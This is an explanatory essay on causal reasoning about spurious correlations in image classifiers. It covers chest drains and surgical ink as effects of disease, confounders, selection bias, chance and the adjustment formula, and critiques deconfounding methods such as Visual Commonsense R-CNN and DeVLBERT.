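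The workers were partly right, because asking whether removing A would change Y tests for direct causation, and a dog's limbs do not make it a dog. If Y is the animal, every effect of Y fails this test. If Y is the annotation, the limbs may well contribute to the annotator's decision and still fail the test, because the head and tail are enough for the annotator to write "dog". Removing only the head might not change the annotation either, so each part could fail the test in turn and be classed as spurious.

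The revised question is easier to answer, but it is about the meaning of a word and doesn't sort attributes by causal direction. A dog's shadow would be spurious because it is not part of the dog, although it is an effect of the dog, just as the leg shapes are. A cut finger is a reason to put on a band aid, so it is more like a cause. Singla and Feizi also give the example of wires in front of a cougar. If the wires belong to a zoo enclosure, someone put them up because of the cougar, so they are also an effect.

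Singla and Feizi also tested how much ordinary networks depended on each attribute by adding mild noise to the highlighted region. Without noise, a standard network recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks) in images from ImageNet's training set. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across four standard networks, noise reduced accuracy by similar amounts whether it was on core or spurious regions. This is good evidence that networks don't rely more on an object's own parts than on spurious attributes. It provides little evidence about whether they rely more on effects than on other correlated attributes, because the spurious regions include things the object doesn't cause, such as the water, which would still be there if the drake flew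 off.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on later X-rays. Both the drain and the lung's visible edge are effects of the pneumothorax, but only the drain depends on someone having made the diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied how this affects a classifier. They used CXR-14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and an existing reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known model for that dataset. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had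 one.

About 80% of them had one. The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumothorax a higher score than a randomly chosen one without.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share detected when half of the other X-rays raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

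These figures aren't quite consistent. If all three AUCs use the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall value should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. This doesn't affect the main finding, the large gap between the last two rows. A larger share of the network's positive calls was also correct with a drain (0.90 against 0.60), but that share depends partly on how common each kind of case is.

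The gap alone doesn't prove that the network was using drains. Small pneumothoraces are harder to see and less likely to get a drain, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the gap. Later work makes size a less convincing explanation. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* grouped the pneumothoraces in another set of patients by size, and in every group CheXNet did poorly on those without a drain. It did notably better as the proportion of cases with drains rose.

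*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found further evidence by comparing male and female patients, who had drains at different rates. A pneumothorax classifier performed significantly differently on the two groups, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both. They attribute a large part of the original gap to drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a "non-causal" feature and write that its presence is not causally linked to the diagnosis. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the drain is there to treat the pneumothorax. They presumably mean that a drain does not cause a pneumothorax, but neither does the lung's visible edge, so that can't be why the drain is a bad feature.

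The drain also affects the disease. A pneumothorax on Monday leads to a drain on Tuesday, and the drain makes a pneumothorax on Friday less likely. A graph for these patients therefore needs a separate variable for each day. In a set of undated X-rays, drains and pneumothorax are positively correlated, even though drains help to cure patients.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain is at almost no risk from the condition. The network was best at detecting pneumothorax in patients whose doctors had already found and treated it, and a regulator who saw only the overall AUC would not have known. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its main experiment on a second dataset partly because CXR-14 contains X-rays taken after treatment.

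### Ink on the skin

Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. Melanomas tend to look suspicious, so the disease indirectly causes the ink marks, through the doctor's judgement. Doctors also mark harmless moles that worry them.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a direct experiment on this with a commercial network, approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths. The researchers photographed each of 130 moles, 107 harmless and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. They also cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

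| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because the researchers inked every mole themselves, the ink contained no information about which ones were dangerous. This intervention changed only the ink, not the mole, and more than tripled the false alarms. That is much stronger evidence that the network relied on ink than a performance gap between two groups of patients, who may differ in other ways. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the network learned the association from training images in which melanomas had ink more often than harmless moles did.

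The cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than the pictures that never had any ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have also removed other distracting surroundings or made the mole larger in the frame.

In everyday use, ink would raise the network's score for moles that a doctor already suspects, but not for melanomas that everybody has overlooked. The network would therefore be least useful as a second opinion when the doctor was wrong.

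Ink and drains also fit poorly with the assumption of a stable mechanism. A collapsed lung looks much the same on an X-ray in every hospital, but the probability that a photographed melanoma has ink on it depends on local habits. A clinic could reduce that probability to zero by photographing lesions before marking them.

### Does the effect exist yet?

These cases suggest checking, for any attribute that the label's state causes, whether the effect will exist when someone wants the prediction.

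Programs that detect pneumothorax are often used very early, before a radiologist has read the X-ray. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, trained networks on 13,292 X-rays so that a program could screen each new one as soon as it was taken. X-rays can wait a long time for a radiologist, and the program would move urgent cases up the list. At that point the X-ray can show the lung's edge, but it can't show a drain for this pneumothorax because nobody has diagnosed it yet.

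The answer depends on the use as well as on the attribute:

| Attribute | Use | Does it exist by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of a collapsed lung | Screening new X-rays | Yes |
| Chest drain | Screening new X-rays | No |
| Chest drain | Searching an archive for past cases | Often |
| Surgeon's ink | Screening moles no doctor has seen | No |
| Signs of advanced cancer | Finding cancer early | No |

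The last row shows that the test does more than rule out effects that people produce. The spread of a tumour to other organs is a natural effect of cancer, but a model that relies on it will find the disease too late. Conversely, a drain is a reasonable clue for a researcher searching an archive for old pneumothorax cases, although doctors also use drains to remove fluid.

The test should be stricter for ink. If a surgeon marks a mole and then photographs it, the ink is present when the network receives the picture, but only because someone already suspected melanoma. When the network is meant to give an independent opinion, it is better to ask whether the attribute would exist if nobody had yet suspected anything.

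The test also affects which images belong in an evaluation. For screening, the 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured on X-rays without drains is more relevant than the overall 0.87. It may be too low, because those X-rays include many small pneumothoraces that doctors chose to leave alone, whereas screening would also include large ones that had not yet been treated.

A network can evidently find a pneumothorax without a drain in the image. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded all images with drains, used boxes that marked where the pneumothorax was, and reached AUCs above 0.94. The patients and methods differ from those in CXR-14, so the two results are not directly comparable.

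An attribute can be caused by what the label names and still be useless. Suppose doctors want to know which of their patients with chest drains have recovered from a pneumothorax. Every X-ray shows a drain, so the drain can't separate the recovered patients from the others, and a network that had learned to treat it as a sign of pneumothorax would raise every patient's pneumothorax score.

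## Common causes, selection and chance

A chest drain shows up on an X-ray because of the pneumothorax. Other attributes correlate with a label even though neither affects the other. Such a correlation can come from a common cause, from how people selected the images, or from chance.

### What a confounder is

A confounder of A and Y is a variable that causes A and also causes Y by some route that doesn't pass through A. If heat harmed plants only by bringing aphids, it would cause both aphids and wilting, but it wouldn't be a confounder, because the correlation between them would be due entirely to aphids causing wilting. In the greenhouse's hot-bench graph, A←C→Y, heat also wilts the plants directly, so it is a confounder.

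Under that graph, the 1,000 photographs divide between the benches like this:

| | Hot, aphids | Hot, no aphids | Cool, aphids | Cool, no aphids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilting | 405 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Not wilting | 45 | 5 | 45 | 405 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |

On the hot bench, 90% of the plants with aphids are wilting (405 of 450), and so are 90% of those without (45 of 50). On the cool bench, both figures are 10%. The bench (C) therefore "screens off" aphids (A) from wilting (Y), meaning that P(A,Y|C) = P(A|C) × P(Y|C). Aphids and wilting are correlated only in the pooled data, because most of the photographs with aphids come from the hot bench, where wilting is more common.

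Screening off doesn't prove that C is a common cause, because an intermediate cause can also screen off. If aphids drain a plant's sap and the loss of sap wilts the plant, the loss of sap screens off aphids from wilting.

VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, compared six candidate definitions from statistics and epidemiology. They wanted one under which controlling for all confounders removes confounding and each confounder helps remove it in some context. The only definition that met both requirements counts C as a confounder if C comes before A and belongs to a set of variables that removes the confounding when all of them are held fixed, but not when any are left out.

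VanderWeele and Shpitser's definition of a confounder is slightly broader than "common cause". Suppose a heating pipe attracts aphids and also warms the bench, and the bench's warmth wilts the plants but doesn't affect aphids. Holding the bench's temperature fixed removes the confounding, so the temperature meets their definition, although only the pipe causes both aphids and wilting.

### Reichenbach's principle

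The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to the principle, if two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, either one causes the other or an earlier common cause makes both more likely. The common cause screens the two events off from each other, meaning that they are independent both when it is present and when it is absent.

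The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical version of Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat together. Their food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights, independently of the other actor. Both are ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 7.3% of nights. Each is ill on 17% of nights, so if their illnesses were independent overall, both would be ill on only 2.9% of nights.

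When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%, so the principle explains the correlation but does not establish what happened on a particular night. Similarly, 5 of the 410 wilting plants with aphids stand on the cool bench.

Screening off also requires a complete and precise record of the common causes. If there are two, holding one fixed leaves the correlation due to the other. Coarse records cause a similar problem. Suppose benches can be cold, warm or hot, but the gardener writes down only "cold" or "not cold". Half of the "not cold" plants are on warm benches, where aphids and wilting each have probability 0.5, and half are on hot ones, where each has probability 0.9. Among all the "not cold" plants, 76% of those with aphids wilt, against 57% of those without, although aphids have no effect on wilting.

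Philosophers have proposed several counterexamples to the common cause principle. In one, a dart lands at random on a board where one marked region lies inside another. Hitting the inner region guarantees hitting the outer one, but no common cause screens off the two events. The usual reply is that the events aren't distinct enough for the principle to apply. Image attributes can overlap in the same way. For example, "a beak is visible" and "a bird's head is visible" correlate because a beak is part of a head.

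In Elliott Sober's counterexample, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the centuries. High values of one therefore tend to go with high values of the other, but "we do not feel driven to explain this correlation by postulating a common cause" (Sober, quoted in San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in reply that yearly measurements aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution, so their frequencies don't estimate probabilities. It adds that this reply may exclude too much, including the theatre troupe, because an actor who is ill today will probably be ill tomorrow.

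In a photo archive that covers the whole twentieth century, colour film and televisions would correlate because both became more common over that period. Comparing pictures from the same year would remove much of that correlation, whether or not one calls the year a cause.

Physics also has counterexamples, such as entangled quantum particles. They seriously challenge the principle as a universal law, but they hardly matter for working out why wilting plants have aphids.

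### Two meanings of "confounder"

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause, such as the hot bench in the greenhouse example. Much of the work on image classifiers uses the word for an attribute that is correlated with the label, which in this example would be the aphids.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use "confounders" as another name for spurious features. They pasted a copyright tag onto the portraits in CelebA and made its opacity correlate with smiling. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) experiment with a similar watermark and give each image a "confounder label" of 0 or 1 for such a feature. But the tag doesn't make anyone smile, so it isn't a confounder in the sense of a common cause of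 smiling and another attribute.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes the two meanings of "confounder" and recommends keeping the word for the causal one and calling the feature a "shortcut". Its main example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds, mostly photographed against water, from landbirds, mostly photographed against land. In the survey's causal graph, the bird's appearance and abilities cause both its surroundings and its label, so these characteristics are the confounder, although many papers would use that term for the background. If someone applied the usual advice to make classifiers ignore confounders to this graph, they would train the classifier to ignore the bird's characteristics.

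The same mistake is easy to make in the greenhouse:

1. A confounder is a cause of the label.
2. The aphids are a confounder.
3. Therefore, removing the aphids will reduce wilting.

The first statement is true of common causes, and the second is true in the image-classifier sense, but the conclusion is false under the hot-bench graph. In that graph, picking off every aphid leaves 50% of the plants wilting, while moving every plant to the cool bench would reduce that to 10%.

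Confusing the meanings can also lead researchers to adjust for the wrong variable. Adjusting means comparing only images that share a value of the variable and then averaging the results. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) study coloured digits in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* and warn that the right adjustment depends on why colour correlates with the label. In their causal graphs, adjusting for colour adds bias if colour and label share a hidden cause, but removes bias if they correlate because a common effect is held fixed.

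They choose the second explanation partly because an ordinary network failed when colour predicted the label in training but not in testing. This isn't good evidence for it, because a network that learns from the correlation could fail the same way under either explanation.

### The hand and the ladle

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* argues by elimination about the hand and the ladle, and each premise can be checked. "Nuisances" are things like the viewpoint, the background or a hand holding the object.

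1. In ImageNet, nuisances correlate with labels.
2. Nuisances do not cause labels.
3. No common effect of the two accounts for the correlation.
4. The correlation is not due to chance.
5. Therefore, a confounder causes both.

The first premise rests on an experiment in which researchers used an image generator to make pictures with known changes of viewpoint or background, then trained a network to recover those changes. They applied the network to real photographs and tried to predict each label from the estimated nuisances alone. Their predictions were up to eight times better than chance. The researchers treat their estimates as lower bounds because the generator captures only some nuisances. The estimates could also be too high, since the network takes the whole picture as input and its output may contain traces of the object. Still, an effect this large in a dataset this big makes the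 first and fourth premises fairly safe.

The second premise is convincing if the label means the object itself, but less so if it means the annotation, which is what Y stands for in the paper. A hand in the image shows how big a spoon is, and the spoon's size could decide whether an annotator writes "ladle". The paper's graph includes a path from the nuisance through the image to the label. The paper argues that a path is necessary but not sufficient for an effect, which is true but doesn't show that the effect is absent here.

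The third premise is doubtful because people selected the pictures. Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020) note in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* that ImageNet contains images chosen for how clearly they represent a class. If a hand makes a ladle easier to recognise but doesn't make a television easier to recognise, this selection alone could make hands and ladles correlate.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, list reverse causation, common causes and selection as the ways a label can become correlated with an attribute that doesn't cause it. The elimination argument considers only common causes and selection. Its biggest gap is still that it omits reverse causation, since the hand may be in the image because of the ladle.

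Its conclusion could still be true, since someone's decision to serve soup may put both a ladle and a hand in front of the camera. But we know this from experience of kitchens, not from eliminating the alternatives.

The paper's training method doesn't depend on the argument. It changes nuisances in generated images in the same way for every category. If it succeeds, this breaks the link between nuisance and label, whether that link came from a common cause or from how the images were sampled.

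### Selection

Suppose attributes A and Y are independent, and each has a 50% chance of appearing in an image. Of 1,000 images, about 250 have both attributes, 250 have only A, 250 have only Y and 250 have neither. Someone then keeps only the images with at least one of the two.

| | A=1 | A=0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y=1 | 250 | 250 |
| Y=0 | 250 | 0 |

Among the 750 images left, P(A=1|Y=1) is 250/500, or 0.5, but P(A=1|Y=0) is 250/250, or 1. An image without Y must have A, because otherwise it wouldn't be in the dataset. A and Y are now negatively correlated, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

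Causal modellers call a common effect, such as being in the dataset, a collider, because two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described this selection problem in hospital data in 1946. *Why entanglement?* (2022) simplifies his example to a ward where every patient has one of two rare viruses. Patients without the first virus must have the second, but avoiding one virus doesn't give people the other.

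Selection can also hide a real correlation, as *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024) notes. In the greenhouse, suppose the gardener keeps only 20 of the 410 photographs of upright plants without aphids, and keeps all the other photographs. Aphids then appear on 82% of wilting plants (410 of 500) and 82% of upright ones (90 of 110), so the dataset no longer shows the correlation even though the plants haven't changed.

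Two independent attributes, A and Y, stay independent after selection if the probability of keeping an image is a number that depends only on A multiplied by a number that depends only on Y. For example, an editor who discards a random half of all outdoor pictures and, separately, a random half of all cat pictures doesn't make being outdoors correlate with being a cat. A correlation appears when the probability can't be written as such a product.

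Photographers' choices often create correlations between attributes in image datasets. Darlow and colleagues give the example of people who photograph their dogs on walks and their cats on the sofa. Suppose dogs and cats each spend half their time outdoors, and owners photograph 80% of the moments when a dog is outdoors or a cat is indoors, but only 20% of the others. Then 80% of the dog pictures were taken outdoors, compared with 20% of the cat pictures.

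If dogs actually spend more time outdoors, some of the correlation exists before any photographs are taken. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls such correlations "world-induced" and those that come from collecting the data "sampling-induced". Telling them apart would require information about moments that nobody photographed.

Darlow and colleagues call the background a "confounding signal", although in their graph, selection creates its correlation with the label. Their opening experiment doesn't involve selection. They set one pixel in each training image according to its class, so the label caused the pixel's value. The network learned to use the pixel and did no better than chance on test images. This is good evidence that networks use easy correlations, but not that selection produced the correlation between background and label.

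Medical datasets can have the same problem, as with the biopsied skin lesions that Castro and colleagues discuss. Suppose doctors examine 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas and the rest are harmless moles. Scabs from scratching appear on 20% of both groups, so they are unrelated to cancer. An irregular border appears on 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the moles, independently of scabs. The doctors select lesions that look suspicious, biopsying every one that has a scab, an irregular border or both.

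| | Lesions biopsied | Melanomas among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a scab | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Without a scab | 136 | 64 | 47% |

A classifier trained on these biopsies would learn to treat a scab as reassuring. That would be reasonable for other biopsied lesions but wrong for patients no doctor has examined yet.

Holding a variable fixed works like selection, because it means comparing only images that share a value of that variable. This is why VanderWeele and Shpitser reject the older definition of a confounder, under which C is associated with A, and with Y once A is known. Suppose an open window always brings aphids, and a broken pump always makes plants wilt. The window is open half the time and the pump is broken half the time, independently. An alarm goes off if either happens, before any aphids arrive. The alarm fits the older definition but causes neither aphids nor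 wilting. Controlling for the alarm by looking only at plants for which it went off would produce exactly the two-coin table above, with a correlation between aphids and wilting that didn't exist before.

### Chance

Suppose a dataset has eight photographs, four of wilting plants and four of upright ones. An unrelated attribute that appears in each picture with probability 0.5 has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. But images have many attributes, and among 1,000 independent ones like this, we should expect about eight to separate the groups perfectly by chance.

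Larger samples make this much less likely. With 500 images in each group, the difference in how often such an attribute appears has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The difference for aphids is 64 points (82% against 18%), so chance is not a plausible explanation. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, and a thousand photographs of the same ten plants would contain much less information than a thousand independent images.

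In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list sampling noise among the selection biases that create spurious correlations. Separating sampling noise from selection is useful because collecting more images in the same way tends to remove a chance correlation but not one that comes from selection. If the owners in the earlier example took another million photographs, 80% of their dog pictures would still show the outdoors.

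Chance can matter even in a large dataset if some combinations of attributes are rare. The greenhouse has 1,000 photographs, but only five show a wilting plant with aphids on the cool bench. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models and tuning their settings were unreliable when rare groups had very few images.

### When several explanations are true

Real correlations often have more than one source. Aphids may wilt plants while heat causes both aphids and wilting, so the graph contains both A→Y and A←C→Y. Suppose again that half the plants stand on the hot bench and that A equals C with probability 0.9. Each row below then produces exactly the original table of 1,000 photographs.

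| P(wilting) with neither | Aphids only | Heat only | Both | Wilting after removing all aphids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 38% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 54% |

In the first row, the confounder, the hot bench, accounts for the whole difference in wilting. In the second, aphids raise the probability of wilting by 24 percentage points on either bench, and the confounder accounts for the other 40 points of the overall difference. In the third, aphids slightly protect the plants, yet plants with aphids wilt far more often because most of them stand on the hot bench.

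In the last two rows, C is a common cause but doesn't screen off A from Y. In the second, 87% of the hot-bench plants with aphids wilt, compared with 63% of those without. This is consistent with Reichenbach's principle, which covers only cases where neither event causes the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* stresses, the principle doesn't imply that every common cause screens off its effects from each other.

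## Common causes inside and outside the scene

The common cause of an attribute and a label, called a confounder, is sometimes inside the scene. For example, a photograph may show both a toaster and a refrigerator because the room is a kitchen. Other confounders are outside the scene, in how people took or collected the pictures. If a hospital's technicians put their own metal marker in the corner of every X-ray, and the hospital has sicker patients than other hospitals, the marker correlates with disease.

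Something is inside the scene if it would have to be the same for a second photographer who captured that scene at the same moment, with different equipment and for a different collection. Anything that could differ is outside the scene. For example, the type of room is inside the scene, because two people photographing one kitchen both get a kitchen. Scanners and markers are outside it, because two hospitals X-raying the same patient on the same morning can use different ones.

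An outside confounder usually affects the label by determining which subject is in the image, rather than by changing the subject, as heat does when it wilts a plant. If a researcher takes the next X-ray from a hospital with many pneumonia patients instead of from an outpatient clinic, both the marker and the probability of pneumonia change, even though moving a healthy person to that hospital would rarely give that person pneumonia. Y is then the label of the next image in the dataset, not the health of a particular patient. This is close to selection, but under selection the attribute and the label affect whether an image enters the dataset, whereas here the image's source affects both of them.

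### Hair colour in CelebA

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, blond men are rare. Women are also more likely than men to wear makeup, so gender, an attribute inside the scene, confounds the relationship between makeup and blond hair.

In a popular benchmark, which Bender and colleagues call "CelebA Blond Hair vs. Male", a classifier has to recognise blond hair, and gender is the correlated attribute rather than a common cause of two others. If more women than men dye their hair blond, gender affects hair colour through social expectations, which is direct causation. Selection may also contribute to the correlation, because someone decides which celebrities get photographed. Comparing only portraits of the same gender makes sense for studying makeup and hair colour, but not for studying the effect of gender, because gender no longer varies.

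The usual remedy is to divide the training images into groups (blond women, blond men, other women and other men) and give the rare groups more weight. Bender and colleagues point out three problems with this. Someone has to know which group each image belongs to, the extra weight makes the few blond men count for more without adding variety, and the groups shrink as attributes are added, since each two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups. A two-valued label with five such attributes gives 64 groups. Bender and colleagues instead fill the rare groups with edited portraits, including some made by changing a blond woman into a blond man. Their method doesn't need a record of gender, because a person or program can see gender in a portrait well enough to check the edit.

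### Scanners, time of day and white swans

A scanner is outside the scene, since two hospitals could scan the same piece of tissue on different machines. It still counts as outside even though it leaves traces in the pixels, such as a slight colour tone or a compression pattern. The distinction depends on where the cause acts, not on whether anyone can see it. A confounder inside the scene can also be hard to see, like a patient's age in an X-ray.

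Time of day is inside the scene, because two photographers at the same place and moment share it, but it also affects the photograph. Owls come out at night, and night makes photographs grainy, so this common cause could make graininess correlate with the label "owl".

*A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of swans, which are white in Europe and black in Australia. It says that collecting pictures only in Europe may make "white" and "swan" confounded. The region is part of the scene, but the decision to stay in Europe is part of how the data was collected. A deeper problem with calling this confounding is that the region never varies in a Europe-only dataset, so it can't explain why some birds there are white and others aren't. Moving a white swan to Australia wouldn't change its color, because its biology makes it white.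 This is reverse causation (Y→A), and the choice of region only left out the black swans.

| Common cause | Visible in the picture? | Recorded with the picture? | What an edit can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Usually | Rarely | The depicted room |
| Gender | Usually | Sometimes | The person's appearance |
| Scanner | Only through traces | Often | The traces |
| Time of day | Usually, outdoors | Often | Light and shadows |
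| Region | Sometimes, from the background | Sometimes | The background or the bird's colour |

An annotator can often label a confounder inside the scene years later by looking at the images. Whoever collects the images should record confounders outside the scene at the time. If those records survive for only part of a collection, a network trained on that part may be able to infer the missing ones from traces the confounders left in the images, although people may not know which traces to look for.

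Balancing a dataset requires pictures of every combination of the attributes. Researchers can take equal shares of sick and healthy patients from each hospital, but reweighting European photographs of white swans can't add black ones. Someone has to photograph black swans in Australia or paint a swan black in an image editor. The painted swan could be a useful training image even though the edit doesn't change the region where the photograph was taken. Painting over a hospital's marker is less reliable, because other traces of the scanner stay in the picture.

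Atzmon and colleagues instead model how an object and an attribute together produce an image, assuming that this mechanism is more stable than the correlation between the two. A model could then recognise a black swan from what it has learned about white swans and other black things.

### The adjustment formula

If a dataset records the confounder C, one can sometimes calculate the effect of A on Y without an experiment. The adjustment formula is:

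P(Y|do(A)) = Σ P(Y|A,c) × P(c)

The sum is over the possible values c of the confounder. Suppose that in 1,000 photographs of rooms, toasters and refrigerators appear independently of each other within each type of room.

| | Photographs | With a toaster | With a refrigerator | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 200 | 100 | 180 | 90 |
| Other rooms | 800 | 20 | 40 | 1 |

Of the 120 photographs with a toaster, 91 (76%) also show a refrigerator, compared with 129 (15%) of the 880 without a toaster. But 90% of kitchens and 5% of other rooms have a refrigerator, whether or not they have a toaster. The formula therefore gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22 for both do(toaster) and do(no toaster), so adding a toaster to a room doesn't change the chance that it has a refrigerator.

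The ordinary conditional probability, P(refrigerator|toaster), is also an average of 0.9 and 0.05, but with different weights. The kitchen figure has a weight of 0.83 because kitchens make up 100 of the 120 photographs with a toaster. In the adjustment formula, its weight is 0.2, the share of kitchens among all photographs.

The formula is correct only for a suitable choice of C. *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models* (2022) explains the standard condition, called the back-door criterion, with an example about umbrellas and puddles. The variables in C must not be effects of A, and together they must block every path between A and Y that has an arrow into A. If rain is the only common cause of umbrellas and puddles, adjusting for rain is enough. If sprinklers also cause both, C must include rain and sprinklers. Adjusting for every available variable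 is not safe, because holding a common effect of two variables fixed can create a correlation between them.

The data must also contain each combination. If nobody had photographed a toaster outside a kitchen, P(refrigerator|toaster, other room) would be unknown, and the formula couldn't be evaluated, even with a larger sample of the same kind.

### Objects standing in for confounders

Most photo collections don't record what kind of room each picture shows. In *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried to adjust for such confounders automatically. Their network learns to describe regions of an image by predicting the class of one object, Y, from another object, X, in the same picture. The training aims to estimate P(Y|do(X)) rather than the usual P(Y|X), using the other objects in the dataset as the confounders.

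The method works roughly like this for MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes:

1. The researchers average the features of all objects in each class, which gives a "confounder dictionary" with 80 entries.
2. The network uses the features of Y to give each entry an attention weight, which is meant to be high for confounders.
3. It multiplies each weighted entry by how common that class is in the dataset, which plays the role of P(c), and adds up the results.
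4. It combines this sum with the features of X and predicts the class of Y.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many confounders are not objects, but argue that objects can stand in for them because objects are among the effects of those confounders. In one picture with a sink and a dining table, the network gave a weight of 0.75 to the toaster and 0.11 to the refrigerator, two objects that together suggest a kitchen. They report consistent gains in image captioning, visual question answering and commonsense reasoning.

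However, adjusting for a stand-in usually removes only part of the confounding. Suppose the room photographs don't record the type of room but do record sinks, which appear in 90% of kitchens and 10% of other rooms, whether or not the room also has a toaster or refrigerator. Adjusting for sinks gives a refrigerator probability of 49% for do(toaster) and 18% for do(no toaster). These are closer than the unadjusted 76% and 15% to the correct answer, which is 22% for both.

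Another problem with Wang and colleagues' toilet example is selection. In MS-COCO, adjustment raises the probability of seeing a person given a toilet, which they present as common sense because people use toilets. They attribute the low unadjusted probability to privacy. But privacy affects which photographs people take and share, so the low probability is largely a selection effect, which adjusting for sinks and toothbrushes doesn't remove.

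### Did the network find any confounders?

*Critical Analysis* examines this technique, which it calls AutoDeconfounding, in theory and by experiment. The experiments use DeVLBERT, a later model that applies the idea to images with captions. DeVLBERT extends ViLBERT, an earlier model that doesn't attempt any adjustment.

The theoretical objection is that AutoDeconfounding's calculation doesn't match the formula. With rain clouds and sprinklers as confounders, the sum should cover all four combinations of present and absent, but AutoDeconfounding has only one term for "rain cloud present" and one for "sprinkler present". The two agree only under extra assumptions, including that the confounders are independent of each other. DeVLBERT also leaves X out of the final prediction, which is odd for an estimate of the effect of X.

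The original comparison was also uneven, because DeVLBERT had trained for 24 passes through the data and ViLBERT for 10. *Critical Analysis* retrained both for 24 passes, five times each. The scores below are percentages. Retrieval scores show how often the model ranked the right image first, with and without extra training on retrieval.

| | Image retrieval | Retrieval without extra training | Question answering |
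|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, as reported | 58.2 | 31.9 | 70.9 |
| DeVLBERT, as reported | 61.6 | 36.0 | 71.5 |
| ViLBERT, retrained | 62.1 | 34.2 | 70.5 |
| DeVLBERT, retrained | 61.1 | 35.2 | 71.1 |

Most of the advantage disappeared. The retraining used slightly fewer images because some web links no longer worked, but this applied to both models. Removing the weights that serve as P(c) didn't consistently lower the scores either. Those weights distinguish adjustment from ordinary prediction, so adjustment seems unlikely to have produced the gains.

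To test whether the attention weights matched real causes, the researchers asked crowdworkers whether, in each of 1,000 pairs of correlated objects, one object caused the other or something else caused both. At least four out of five workers agreed on 595 pairs. The retrained DeVLBERT ranked causes somewhat better than chance, but the publicly released version did slightly worse than chance. For each of the ten most common objects, including "man", "tree" and "sky", the released version's top cause was "butter knife", with an average weight above 0.9.

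The butter knife is an implausible cause of the sky. The test doesn't cover *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* itself, whose examples of a toaster and a refrigerator seem more plausible, but the paper illustrates only a handful of cases. Even people found it difficult to name a confounder inside the scene. When asked what might cause both a coffee cup and monitors, workers suggested a table, an office and a coffee shop.

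Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification* that most such methods treat the background as the confounder and neglect other objects in a crowded scene. Their method groups visual features by how consistently they occur with each class, and separates "causal" features from "confounding" ones linked to easily confused classes. It beat earlier methods on two datasets. Including other objects is useful because a second object can mislead a classifier as easily as a background can. But a feature that suggests the wrong class isn't necessarily a common cause of anything, and higher accuracy can't show that it is.

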